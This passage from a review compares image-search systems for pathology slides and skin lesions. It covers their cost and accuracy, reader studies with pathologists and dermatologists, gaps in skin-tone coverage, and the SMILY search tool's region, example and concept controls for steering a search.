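The main differences between the methods are in cost. Wang and colleagues measured indexing times on 100 slides with an average of 2,755 patches, using CONCH to embed the patches for every method. The last column follows from the number of patches or tokens:

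| Method | Patches embedded per slide | Time to index a slide | Comparisons per archive slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yottixel with a 10% mosaic | 275 | 48 s | 75,625 |
| PathSearch | 2,755 | 120 s | 256, plus one of slide embeddings |
| CHIEF | 2,755 | 120 s | 1 |

PathSearch takes longer to add a slide to the archive because it has to embed every patch, but each search needs about 300 times fewer comparisons than the mosaic does. The advantage shrinks with smaller mosaics. Matching two mosaics of 100 patches each takes only 10,000 comparisons, about 40 times as many as PathSearch needs.

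Search systems also differ widely in how much storage they need. Lahr and colleagues estimate that a million slides would take up 119 gigabytes with Yottixel and 31 terabytes with SISH. PathSearch stores about 7.5 kilobytes per slide, or about 7.5 gigabytes for a million slides.

PathSearch outperformed the best competing method at search by an average of 2.1 percentage points. But Wang and colleagues' comparison left out TITAN, which took up to eight times as long to index a slide and sometimes needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

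### How often do searches find the right diagnosis?

Most comparisons of slide search report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Researchers usually calculate the F1 score for each diagnosis and then average the scores, so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. Suppose 95 of 100 slides show a common cancer and five show a rare one. A search that always returned the common cancer would be right for 95% of queries. Its F1 would be 0.97 for the common cancer and 0 for the rare one, an average of 0.49. A search can therefore have a low average despite good results for common diseases, but a pathologist is more likely to need help with the rare ones.

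Lahr and colleagues tested the search engines on slides from 1,269 Mayo Clinic patients with diseases of the liver, skin, colon and breast. Based on the first result alone, Yottixel had an average F1 of 58%, SISH 54% and RetCCL 30%. The breast slides covered 16 tumour types, some with only one slide and therefore no correct match to find. On these slides, RetCCL scored 1% and even the best variant of Yottixel scored only 56%. SISH was 14 times slower than Yottixel and failed to process 14% of the slides. In a public collection of 1,000 prostate biopsies, it failed on 57%.

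Yottixel's first place needs independent confirmation because the study's senior author, Hamid Tizhoosh, helped develop it. In *On Image Search in Histopathology* (2024), Tizhoosh and another Yottixel developer say they could not verify whether the makers of SISH and RetCCL had kept training and test slides separate.

In *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives*, Liu, Wally and colleagues (2026) ranked the search methods differently from Lahr and colleagues. In their test on lymph nodes, 87% of RetCCL's first five results had the right label, compared with 85% for SISH and 77% for Yottixel. RetCCL also beat Yottixel on their other three tasks. Part of the disagreement may come from the software, because RetCCL's developers had published only its network and Lahr and colleagues had to rewrite parts of the search.

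The choice of engine may matter less than the network that embeds the patches. When Wang and colleagues gave Yottixel and SISH the same network, their majority-vote scores over the first five results were within about two points of each other on all eight tasks. In *Zero-Shot Whole Slide Image Retrieval in Histopathology Using Embeddings of Foundation Models*, Alfasly, Alabtah and colleagues (2024) kept Yottixel and changed the network, using 11,444 slides with 117 cancer subtypes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The average F1 for the majority of the first five results was 27% with Yottixel's original network, trained on everyday photographs, and 42% with UNI, trained on 100 million tissue patches.

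Even with UNI, the score was 76% for kidney cancers and 20% for lung cancers. Most earlier studies had tested only whether a search could separate broad types, such as the two that make up about 98% of the lung cases. Alfasly and colleagues counted a result as correct only if the subtype also matched.

Lei, Esmaeilkhani and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Whole-Slide Foundation Models for Image Retrieval in TCGA Data*, compared slide embeddings with mosaics on 9,387 slides and 60 diagnoses. TITAN, which was trained on 335,645 slides, had the highest average F1, at 0.69. A Yottixel mosaic of CONCH patches scored 0.62 with 5% of the patches, and almost as high with 20% (0.65) as with all of them (0.66). This study also comes from Tizhoosh's laboratory, but Yottixel did not score highest. The scores are higher than those of Alfasly and colleagues partly because there were fewer diagnoses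 to tell apart.

TITAN's scores ranged from 1.00 for the pancreas to 0.41 for the thymus, and for several diagnoses every method failed completely. The errors were concentrated in organs where expert pathologists are also known to disagree. Lei and colleagues suspect that in these organs tissue appearance alone is not enough to make the diagnosis. If so, a better network would not help much.

Liu and colleagues tried to improve results by showing only archive slides with the same predicted diagnosis as the query. Their system, CLEAR-WSI, gives each slide one embedding and a predicted diagnosis. On lymph nodes, 90% of its first five results were right, three percentage points more than RetCCL's. On seven categories of breast tissue, 47% were right, two points more than RetCCL's. Another test checked whether breast cancers carried the drug target HER2. It had only 16 query slides, so CLEAR-WSI's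 lead of almost four points amounted to three results out of 80.

As with ASSERT's two-step search for lung scans, a wrong prediction limits the results to cases with the wrong diagnosis, so the pathologist may see no slide that casts doubt on the prediction. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested CLEAR-WSI with pathologists, and their largest archive held 156 slides.

### Four pathologists and 50 slides

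Few developers have tested these search engines with users. Of the four engines that Lahr and colleagues examined, only Yottixel's developers had reported user tests, which involved three pathologists. Wang and colleagues went further and measured whether PathSearch improved diagnoses.

Four pathologists from three medical centres each read the same 50 slides. Two were early in their careers, with three and five years of experience, and the others had six and 16 years. They checked 25 lymph node slides from Camelyon17, a public collection, for breast cancer that had spread. The other 25 slides showed liver cancer, which they graded on the four-step Edmondson–Steiner scale according to how abnormal the tumour looked.

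All four first read the slides without help. After a washout period of one month, they read them again in a new order, this time with the five slides that PathSearch ranked highest for each case. One slide is worth four percentage points in this table:

| Reader | Liver cancer grading, without → with | Lymph-node metastasis, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Early career, first | 44% → 72% | 76% → 80% |
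| Early career, second | 48% → 92% | 92% → 88% |
| Mid-career | 56% → 72% | 96% → 100% |
| Senior | 56% → 88% | 76% → 96% |
| Average | 51% → 81% | 85% → 91% |

For liver cancer, every reader improved, and the group gave 30 more correct answers in 100 readings. For lymph nodes, the group gave only six more, and five of those came from the senior pathologist. The reader whose accuracy fell from 92% to 88% got one fewer slide right (22 instead of 23), which could easily be chance, but this reader also became more confident on the same task.

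All four readers became more confident on both tasks. Their average rating rose from 7.40 to 8.01 for liver cancer and from 8.13 to 8.87 for lymph nodes. The senior pathologist had been the least confident, with an average rating for lymph nodes that rose from 4.72 to 6.60.

The readers also agreed more with one another when they used the tool. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, rose from 0.20 to 0.54 for liver cancer and from 0.47 to 0.71 for lymph nodes. All four readers gave the same grade on 48% of the liver slides, up from 20% without the tool, and agreed on 76% of the lymph-node slides, up from 60%. At least three of the four were correct on 80% of the liver slides, up from 56%, and on all of the lymph-node slides, up from 92%.

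The pathologists also rated the relevance of the slides retrieved by PathSearch and three other methods on a scale from 0 to 3. PathSearch had the best average nDCG on both tasks. For liver cancer, however, its average of 93% was only two points above CHIEF's, so CHIEF's slides might have helped the readers almost as much.

All the readers worked unaided first, as in most of the radiology studies. Practice and memory are unlikely to explain all of a 30-point gain, but they could explain the six-point gain for lymph nodes. Wang and colleagues used statistical tests to compare the search methods but not the readers' accuracy, and they left the effect on reading time to later studies.

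Grading also differs from naming a disease because neighbouring grades have no sharp boundary, and two hospitals may separate them at different points. The test slides came from one hospital's collection, and PathSearch probably drew its liver examples from the same collection. If so, five graded slides could show a reader how that hospital separates the grades. This would help a pathologist new to that hospital, but it might not bring their grades any closer to those of experts elsewhere. A printed atlas with examples of each grade might have had some of the same effect, but the study did not include one for comparison.

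### Did the readers copy the labels?

The gain may have come from the diagnoses attached to the retrieved slides rather than the tissue in them. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the readers saw these diagnoses, but their overview of PathSearch describes retrieving old slides together with their reports. A reader who saw five retrieved liver slides, four of them labelled grade III, could answer "grade III" without examining any of the five.

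Yottixel's developers propose such a vote in *Pan-cancer diagnostic consensus through searching archival histopathology images using artificial intelligence*. Pathologists would look at similar cases, and a computer would take the majority vote of the diagnoses to build a consensus.

The four readers cannot all have copied the majority label every time, because their answers would then have been identical and kappa would have been 1. Copying would not normally have helped much with lymph nodes either. Across all 898 slides in the Camelyon17 test, the majority label among PathSearch's first five results was correct for 84.1%, slightly below the readers' unaided accuracy of 85%. The majority label may have been more accurate on the reader study's 25 slides, though, since a label that is correct 84% of the time could easily be correct for 19 or 23 slides in a sample that small.

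The published figures don't allow this check for liver cancer. Wang and colleagues report that the majority vote was right for 81% of slides when the choice was between the two lower grades and the two higher ones. They give no figure for all four grades, which are harder to tell apart.

The liver results would fit well with pathologists copying the majority label of the retrieved slides only when unsure. In an invented example, a pathologist is sure of the grade on ten of the 25 slides and right about all ten, then guesses on the other 15 and gets three right, for a total of 13 (52%). If the pathologist instead copies the majority label on those 15 slides, and it is right for ten of them, the total is 20 (80%). These figures almost match the study's averages, even though this pathologist has learned nothing from the tissue in the retrieved slides.

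A patient still benefits if the pathologist copies a correct label from the search results. But a classifier could provide that label without a search, and a pathologist who copies the label cannot catch the search's mistakes.

To test what the slides themselves contribute, researchers could have pathologists read cases with the five slides and their diagnoses, with the five diagnoses alone, and with no help. The order would have to vary between readers. If the diagnoses alone raised accuracy as much as the full results did, the images would be adding nothing. Showing the slides without their diagnoses would be a less useful test, because a reader can't learn where grade II ends from examples whose grades are hidden.

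The most informative cases are those in which the majority label is wrong, because a pathologist who copies the label will make the same mistake, while one who compares the tissue may notice that the retrieved slides don't match. Wang and colleagues could look for this in their existing data, but they would have few relevant readings. If the vote was right for 84% of the 25 lymph-node slides, it was wrong for about four, which gives only 16 readings from four pathologists. A new study would need to deliberately include many more such slides.

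## Do similar cases help dermatologists more than predicted probabilities?

In a direct comparison with 302 raters, more than half of them dermatologists, a neural network's probabilities for each diagnosis raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, while similar images did not raise it. However, the screen showed the same number of images for every possible diagnosis, so raters could not see which diagnosis was most common among the closest matches. Three smaller studies showed the closest matches regardless of diagnosis, and accuracy rose in all three.

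### Sixteen neighbours or one percentage

Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, compared two ways of getting a diagnosis from the same network. One was its ordinary output, a probability for each diagnosis. For the other, they used the network's embeddings to find each image's nearest neighbours in the archive, and took the share of neighbours with each diagnosis as its probability. For example, four melanomas among five neighbours gave a melanoma probability of 80%.

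They tested both methods on three collections of dermatoscopic images. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Collection | Diagnoses | Accuracy: probabilities | Accuracy: 16 neighbours | AUC: probabilities | AUC: 16 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching atlas, 888 images | 3 | 73.1% | 74.4% | 0.830 | 0.842 |
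| Public challenge, 2,750 images | 3 | 70.8% | 75.9% | 0.810 | 0.806 |
| Skin cancer centre, 16,691 images | 8 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 0.847 | 0.852 |

The AUCs did not differ significantly in any collection. Two neighbours were too few, and using more than 16 did not consistently improve accuracy.

How a doctor should read such a list depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the atlas collection, counting a lesion as melanoma when at least half of its 16 neighbours were melanomas caught 52% of the melanomas and cleared 90% of the other lesions. Lowering the threshold to a quarter caught 84% of the melanomas but cleared only 68% of the other lesions. A few melanomas among the results are therefore a reason for concern, even when harmless moles outnumber them.

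Retrieval had a clear advantage when the test included diagnoses the network had never learned. A classifier trained on three diagnoses can only output those three. Tschandl and colleagues tested two such networks on the collection with eight diagnoses. As classifiers, they had a mean average precision of 0.18 and 0.20, with each diagnosis weighted equally. When the same networks searched an archive containing all eight diagnoses, they scored up to 0.37 and 0.40. An embedding can place two basal cell carcinomas close together even if the network wasn't trained on that diagnosis. Retraining on the eight-diagnosis collection gave a higher score of 0.60.

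The researchers suggested that similar cases might help clinicians more than a probability would, because a doctor can pick out the best match or notice that none of the images looks like the patient's lesion. A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% even if the lesion belongs to none of its categories. But the study didn't test this suggestion, since no doctors took part. MetaOptima, the company that funded the work, offers clinicians an educational image search tool.

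### 302 raters and four kinds of support

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested whether similar cases help more than predicted probabilities. They recruited 302 raters from 41 countries through the International Society of Dermoscopy's mailing lists and social media, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners.

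The raters diagnosed batches of 28 dermatoscopic images on a website designed mainly for phones and tablets. Each batch had four images from each of seven categories of pigmented lesion, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles. Raters first answered without help, then saw one of four kinds of support and answered again. The advantage of a second look was the same for all four kinds, so it does not bias the comparison between them.

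| Support | What the rater saw | Average time to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven categories | 4.6 s | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| Probability of malignancy | One percentage | 5.2 s | No improvement |
| Retrieved images | The four closest images from each category | 16.5 s | No improvement |
| Crowd's answers | How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each category | 4.5 s | Rose |

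The 95% confidence interval for the gain from the network's probabilities runs from 11.5 to 15.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Because every batch contained equal numbers of each category, a rater who always copied the network's top diagnosis would have scored about 78%, the network's average accuracy across the seven categories. Individual raters with the probabilities therefore did about as well as the network alone. But when the researchers combined the answers of three to five raters with the network's probabilities, accuracy on 600 images was 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the network.

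After finding that the probabilities worked best, Tschandl and colleagues studied only those in more detail, so their results by experience do not cover retrieved images. Raters with less than a year of dermatoscopy experience changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the probabilities, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years. Less experienced raters also gained more, but the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18), and experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

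Confidence mattered more for the experts. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than their own average. The 15 experts gained 13.4 points on images they had answered slowly and lost 0.7 points on those they had answered quickly, a loss that could easily be chance. The least experienced raters tended to accept a contradicting diagnosis even when they had answered quickly. Speed is a rough measure of confidence, since raters answer easy images both quickly and correctly, which leaves little room for improvement.

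### When the AI was wrong on purpose

In a second experiment, 155 raters used the probabilities without knowing that the researchers had altered some of them. For images where the network had favoured the correct diagnosis, the researchers swapped the percentages so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Each test mixed two of these images with seven that had unaltered probabilities and eight taken by patients.

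With unaltered probabilities, the median rater's accuracy rose by 9.5 points. With altered probabilities, it fell by 6.3 points, and raters at every level of experience did worse than they had unaided. They did not follow every wrong answer, or their accuracy on those images would have been zero. But they had little reason to be suspicious, since few images were altered and the false percentages were as high as the true ones.

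Tschandl and colleagues showed that wrong probabilities can mislead experts. They did not repeat the experiment with retrieved images, so their experiment doesn't show whether wrong matches would mislead experts less.

### Why did the images not help?

Tschandl and colleagues attribute the result mainly to effort. A rater has to compare the lesion with several images and work out the diagnosis from the resemblances, but can read a percentage at a glance. The answering times fit this explanation, and raters also enlarged fewer of the retrieved images as they went on. But effort cannot fully explain which kinds of support helped, because the probability of malignancy took hardly longer to use than the seven probabilities and did not improve accuracy either.

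The lack of a count of the closest images by diagnosis may matter more. In the 2018 study, the diagnosis came from that count. The 2020 screen always showed four images from each of the seven categories, so counting them could not favour any diagnosis. If 13 of the 16 closest images in the archive were melanomas and three were moles, the rater would still see four melanomas, four moles and four images of each of the other five categories, and would have to judge by eye which group matched best.

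Of the four kinds of support, only the two that indicated a most likely diagnosis raised accuracy. When raters changed their minds after seeing the probabilities, they almost always switched to the network's top diagnosis, and they switched more often when its probability was much higher than that of their own diagnosis. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning which diagnosis the network ranked first.

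Screen size is another possible explanation. Twenty-eight images on a phone are very small, and a pigment network or a fine blood vessel may be invisible until the rater enlarges the picture. The data cannot separate these explanations, because the retrieved images took longer to use, came with no vote and needed more space, all at the same time. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of retrieval might help.

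Another of their experiments suggests that readers can look at the right images and still miss the important detail. The probabilities helped most, raising accuracy by 31.5 points, with a category that includes pigmented actinic keratoses, which are precancerous patches caused by sunlight. For these lesions, the network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin, which is often sun-damaged. When a lecturer told 189 medical students to look for that damage, they diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions correctly, up from 32.5%. Retrieved images would often show the same damage, but a reader who concentrates on the patch could overlook it in all of them.

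### Three studies with neighbours to count

The smaller studies displayed the closest images with their diagnoses, without fixing how many came from each category:

| Study | Readers | Images shown | Accuracy without → with | Confidence (1 to 5) without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues | 16 graduate students | 15 | 51.6% → 60.9% | 3.47 → 3.70 |
| Allegretti and colleagues | 5 dermatologists | 5 | 67.4% → 76.6% | – |
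| Gassner and colleagues | 1 dermatologist, 8 residents | 6 | 62.2% → 84.9% | 3.11 → 3.86 |

*How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018) used students with no medical training as stand-ins for doctors who know little dermatoscopy. After a ten-minute tutorial, the students sorted 20 images into four categories with the retrieval tool and 20 without it. This was the only one of the three studies to randomise which condition came first.

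The students became more confident in their correct answers but hardly more in their wrong ones. They did not trust the tool significantly more than their own earlier searches for medical images. A master's thesis from the same project tested 34 non-medical users and also found gains in accuracy and confidence (SadeghiSheikhTabaghi, 2018). Gassner and colleagues report that users in a later pilot study by the group found such a tool easy to use and engaging but did not yet trust it enough for routine work.

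Allegretti, Bolelli and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Content-Based Image Retrieval*, trained a network to classify eight kinds of lesion, then added a smaller network, trained with a triplet loss, to produce the embeddings. With each kind of lesion weighted equally, 82% of the first five results had the right diagnosis. An earlier method by Pu and colleagues reached 34% on the same images, and 76% when Allegretti and colleagues gave it a newer network.

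All five dermatologists improved by two to 16 points with the tool. They had diagnosed the same 100 images before, though the researchers rotated and reshuffled them for the second reading.

*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023), from the University Hospital in Zurich, reports the largest gain. The team computed a saliency map for every image, marking the pixels that most affect a network's prediction. They then retrained the network with the map as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, so that the embedding would depend less on irrelevant parts of the picture. The average share of the first six results with the right diagnosis rose from 65% to 81%. The readers did not see the maps, and none of them used the version without maps, so we can't tell from the reader study whether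 the maps helped.

With the six retrieved images, readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and changed 20 correct ones to wrong ones. In 12 of those 20 cases, the new diagnosis matched that of the majority of the retrieved images. Readers' confidence rose from 3.35 to 4.03 for correct diagnoses but only from 2.72 to 2.90 for incorrect ones, so it became a better guide to whether they were right.

The unaided accuracy of 62.2% makes the readers' performance look worse than it was, because accuracy counts all errors equally and their most common mistake was to call a mole a melanoma. In a clinic, this often leads to an unnecessary removal, which is much less serious than missing a cancer. Almost 80% of the test images showed harmless moles, so calling every image a mole would have been more accurate. With retrieval, false melanoma diagnoses fell from 171 to 81, and missed melanomas fell from 21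 to 14 out of 64. Since both errors fell, the readers were not just becoming less cautious, though an archive made up mostly of moles will also tend to return moles.

Gassner and colleagues also report a rise in kappa from 0.35 to 0.66, which they describe as better agreement between readers. But each reader had a different random set of images, so the figure cannot show how often two readers agreed about the same lesion. It probably measures agreement with the confirmed diagnoses, which would make it another measure of accuracy.

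All readers worked unaided first, then saw the same images again, rotated by 180 degrees, with only one day between sessions. Seeing the images twice may have helped them, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 22.7 points by itself.

In both hospital studies, the software's own answers were probably better than the doctors'. The majority diagnosis among the six Zurich images was right 89.2% of the time, and seven of the nine readers scored lower than that even with the tool. Allegretti and colleagues give no such figure for their 100 test images. If their results are weighted by how common each lesion was in the whole collection, the first image retrieved would have the right diagnosis about 87% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the dermatologists who saw five. The doctors evidently did not always copy the software, and they would have scored higher on these tests if they had. They also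 lacked the patient's history and a view of the rest of the skin, which a dermatologist would normally have.

These results fit the idea that the missing vote explains the 2020 screen's result, but they do not prove it, because none of the three studies had a group that saw probabilities. A direct test would show some readers the six closest images and others an equal number of images from each category.

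Meanwhile, evidence for classifier support has grown. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies in which algorithms helped clinicians detect skin cancers and recognise harmless lesions. Non-dermatologists gained the most. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 37 readers on ordinary photographs of 128 skin conditions. With the model's help, the readers included the right diagnosis among their top three in 63.4% of cases, up from 54%. The retrieval studies covered at most eight categories of lesion and left out most diseases that dermatologists treat, including eczema and psoriasis.

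### Whose skin is in the archive?

Retrieval can show a patient's disease on similar skin only if the archive contains such images. Dermatologists commonly classify skin into six Fitzpatrick types, from I (very pale, always burns in the sun) to VI (deeply pigmented, almost never burns).

An early archive, described by Baldi, Murace and colleagues (2009) in *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system*, held 24,804 dermatoscopic images from 3,415 patients, all Caucasian. HAM10000, the public archive used in the 2020 and Zurich studies, is not much more diverse. According to *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026), most of its cases are of skin types I and II, which leaves too few cases with darker skin for a reliable comparison. The gains in those two studies may therefore not apply to patients with dark skin.

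*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,135,082 images from 29 public collections. Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the darkest, made up 5.8% of the images but 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Children made up 3.0% of the images but 31.2% of patients. The number of different diseases shown on fair skin was still growing, while the number shown on types V and VI had barely grown.

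These proportions are partly estimates. Few images came with a recorded skin type, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the embeddings. On 150 test cases, the model's predictions of skin type and other attributes agreed with five dermatologists better than the dermatologists agreed with one another. However, *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) notes that lighting and the way an image was taken can distort estimates of skin colour, and that the commonly used collections contain no separate measurements to check them against.

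Gröger and colleagues turned their atlas into a search tool. A doctor uploads an image, sees the most similar cases with their diagnoses, and can filter them by body region or skin type. The filter helps only if the atlas contains matching cases. If a disease has 50 images in the atlas and 5.8% of them show skin types V and VI, filtering for those types leaves about three images.

The researchers tested the search on DDI, a collection they had kept out of training. Average precision over the first ten results was 0.23 when the search covered only DDI and 0.94 when it covered the whole atlas. A larger archive makes it easier to find cases with the same label. But a case with the same label may show a different skin tone, and a rash that looks red on pale skin may look brown or purple on dark skin. Gröger and colleagues do not report testing whether doctors diagnose dark-skinned patients better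 with the atlas.

*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) cites studies in which classifiers performed 10 to 35 percentage points better on light skin than on dark. Many retrieval tools take their embeddings from a classifier, so they may also perform worse on dark skin.

### Rare skin diseases

Researchers often remove rare diseases from their tests. Tschandl and colleagues left out diagnoses with fewer than 50 images from the atlas collection and those with fewer than 150 from the largest collection. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search*, also required at least 50 images per diagnosis, which reduced their collection from 1,011 images to 888 and left three diagnoses.

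Their system searches with an image and a written description of its features, such as streaks or irregular pigment. The first result had the right diagnosis in 79.3% of searches, compared with 77.6% for the image-only method from 2018. That difference is smaller than the variation between rounds of the same test. As with MedReCo, the doctor must be able to name the features in the image.

Having too few examples of a condition in the archive may make readers less accurate. Sadeghi and colleagues' archive had few images of seborrheic keratosis, a common and harmless growth. The students recognised 29 of 80 without the tool and 19 of 80 with it. The drop was not statistically significant, but the researchers suspect that the search returned too few keratoses and too many images of other lesions. A small number of examples is not always a problem, though. Dermatofibromas, which are firm, harmless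 lumps, made up about 1% of the Zurich archive, yet 98% of the first six results for them were correct, perhaps because they look more distinctive.

Bigger archives do not necessarily contain more rare diseases. Gröger and colleagues found that new collections mostly added more common growths on fair skin, while nail diseases remained a gap. *DermAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches 413,210 diagnosed cases from the Derm1M collection, which Gröger and colleagues place near the average of all public skin images. The system passes the cases to an AI agent instead of a doctor. Its search and classifier use the same network, so both may make the same mistakes.

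Published case reports are a better source of unusual patients. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) presents DermCase, a collection of 6,354 difficult cases taken from such reports, with clinical details and the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Tests of 22 AI models that read both images and text found serious weaknesses in their diagnoses and reasoning on these cases. A search tool could draw on the same collection, but many rare diseases would still have only a few examples.

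## How do pathologists steer a search tool and test its results?

Pathologists can steer a search by marking a region, choosing good results as new examples, or asking for more or less of a named feature. In the main study of these controls, 12 pathologists found the steered results more useful than a plain ranked list, but their accuracy did not detectably change. They also used the controls to work out why an odd result had appeared.

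### What pathologists asked for

SMILY, Google's search engine for tissue patches, found matching features much more often than chance. But when pathologists began to use it, Hegde and Cai noticed that a query image could contain glands, inflamed tissue and staining faults, and the software had no information about which of these the pathologist wanted to match.

For *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019), Cai, Reif and colleagues met with three pathologists roughly every other week for several months to work on this problem. They used paper cut-outs of search results at first and working software later.

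The pathologists wanted to choose which feature mattered in a search and to change that choice as they went along. They might care about inflammation at one moment and want the search to ignore it the next. Some features, such as a single gland, are in one part of the image, while others run through all of it. The pathologists described the latter with words like "sheets" or "silky".

The pathologists also wanted to see what else the tissue could be. In prostate cancer, a pathologist may suspect Gleason grade 3 but need to rule out grade 4, in which more of the glands have fused. The grade often determines whether the patient has surgery or only regular checks. If the 15 closest images in the archive are all grade 3, a ranked list of them gives the pathologist no grade 4 images for comparison. Cai and colleagues therefore let users choose which diagnoses to compare and grouped the results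 by diagnosis. Like the 2020 dermatology screen, this layout helps users look for alternatives but hides which diagnosis is most common among the closest matches.

### Searching by region and by example

With the region tool, the pathologist draws a box around part of the image to use as the new query. SMILY compares the boxed area with archive patches of about the same size. The network accepts only certain shapes, so if the box is long and thin, the software outlines in red the part the network will receive.

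A box is no use for a pattern that covers the whole image. For this, the pathologist picks search results that show the pattern well, and the software averages their embeddings:

q′ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The search no longer uses the original query image, which is equivalent to giving it zero weight in the relevance-feedback formula that earlier systems used. Cai and colleagues chose this design because users found the results easier to interpret when they depended only on the selected examples.

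The earlier cosine similarity example used the query (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the cases A (0.6, 0.8, 0), B (1, 0, 0) and C (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the pathologist picks A and C as examples, the new query is (0.3, 0.7, 0.4). Case B's similarity to the query drops from 0.80 to 0.35, while A and C both score 0.86.

An average preserves everything the examples have in common, including features the pathologist doesn't want. One participant kept choosing images with a lot of stroma, the connective tissue around the glands, and saw no improvement until he switched to the concept tool.

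### Searching by concept

The concept tool is a set of sliders with names such as "fused glands". To build them, Cai and colleagues asked pathologists which features matter in diagnosing prostate cancer, and two pathologists then marked which of these were present in 100 images. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which gives an embedding x a score:

score(x) = w · x + b

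Training adjusts w and b until images with fused glands mostly score above zero and images without them mostly score below. The embeddings that score zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept direction V is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the images with fused glands. A step along V raises the score more than an equally long step in any other direction.

When the pathologist moves the slider to +0.5, the software shifts the query and searches again from the new position:

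q′ = q + 0.5V

A negative setting moves the query in the opposite direction. The network and the stored embeddings stay the same, so nobody has to retrain or re-index anything.

Suppose that V is (0, 0, 1), so only the third number represents gland fusion. (SMILY's embeddings have 128 numbers, and a real concept is usually spread over many of them.) The shifted query is then (0.8, 0.6, 0.5), with a length of about 1.12. Case C's cosine rises from 0.36 to (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.12, or about 0.68.

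| Archive case | Similarity to q | Similarity to q + 0.5V | Similarity to q + V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

At +0.5, case C is still narrowly last. It overtakes case A when the shift exceeds 0.75. A small movement of the slider may therefore leave the top of the list unchanged, while a larger one replaces the first result with tissue that looks quite unlike the patient's.

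A slider can be made from few labelled images. A direction learned from 20 images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the direction learned from all the labels. The negative end of the slider caused some confusion at first. Users who asked for less fusion expected separate glands but sometimes got tissue with no glands, because the classifier had learned to separate fused glands from a random mixture of other tissue. Cai and colleagues corrected this by training the classifier on pairs of opposites.

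### Did the search obey?

Before the main study, the researchers checked whether each tool changed the results as intended. Pathologists rated on a seven-point scale how much of the requested feature the results contained, without knowing which results came from a refined search.

| Tool | Query images | Rating without → with the tool | Searches in which the tool increased the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
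| Region | 10, each with a small but important gland | 2.8 → 5.3 | 88% |
| Examples | 40, covering four concepts | 2.8 → 4.6 | 82% |
| Concept | The same 40 | 2.6 → 5.4 | 99% |

Choosing examples made the results worse in 7% of searches, either because the first results contained no good examples or because the chosen examples showed too many other things.

Another pathologist looked at the results from each slider and tried to guess its name, and most guesses were right. But for "fused glands", this pathologist also named three other features, two of which tend to occur with fusion in real tumours. In the later study, the same slider at its maximum sometimes returned harmless stroma containing small dots that resemble extremely fused glands. This can happen because the direction represents an appearance, which unrelated tissue can share.

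### Twelve pathologists and six contested images

The 12 pathologists in the main study had between one and 20 years of experience after their training. Cai and colleagues chose six prostate images to which other pathologists had given conflicting diagnoses. Two lay on the border between grades, two contained an irrelevant feature that was larger than the relevant one, and two showed a mixture of patterns. Each participant read three images with SMILY's refinement tools and three with a plain ranked list, in random order. They rated both versions from 1 to 7:

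| Rating | Ranked list | With refinement tools |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Help in thinking through the diagnosis | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Trust: capability of the system | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Trust: benevolence of the system | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to use it in practice | 2.7 | 5.6 |

All 12 pathologists preferred the refinement tools to the ranked list, seven of them "totally". With the ranked list, they went an average of 2.6 pages into the results looking for something relevant, compared with 0.4 pages with the tools.

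The tools had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.55) or on the pathologists' certainty (p = 0.7). This is weak evidence that accuracy stayed the same, because the study produced only 36 readings with each version. If about half the diagnoses were right, two sets of 36 readings could differ by 20 percentage points by chance, so the study could have missed a large gain or loss. Accuracy is also hard to define for images chosen because pathologists disagree about them. No pathologist read the images without a search tool, so the study can't show whether either version was better than no search.

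The sliders were much quicker than the example tool, taking a median of 15 seconds per round compared with 86 seconds for choosing examples. Part of the difference was probably time spent deciding whether the new results were better than the old ones.

### Following a hypothesis

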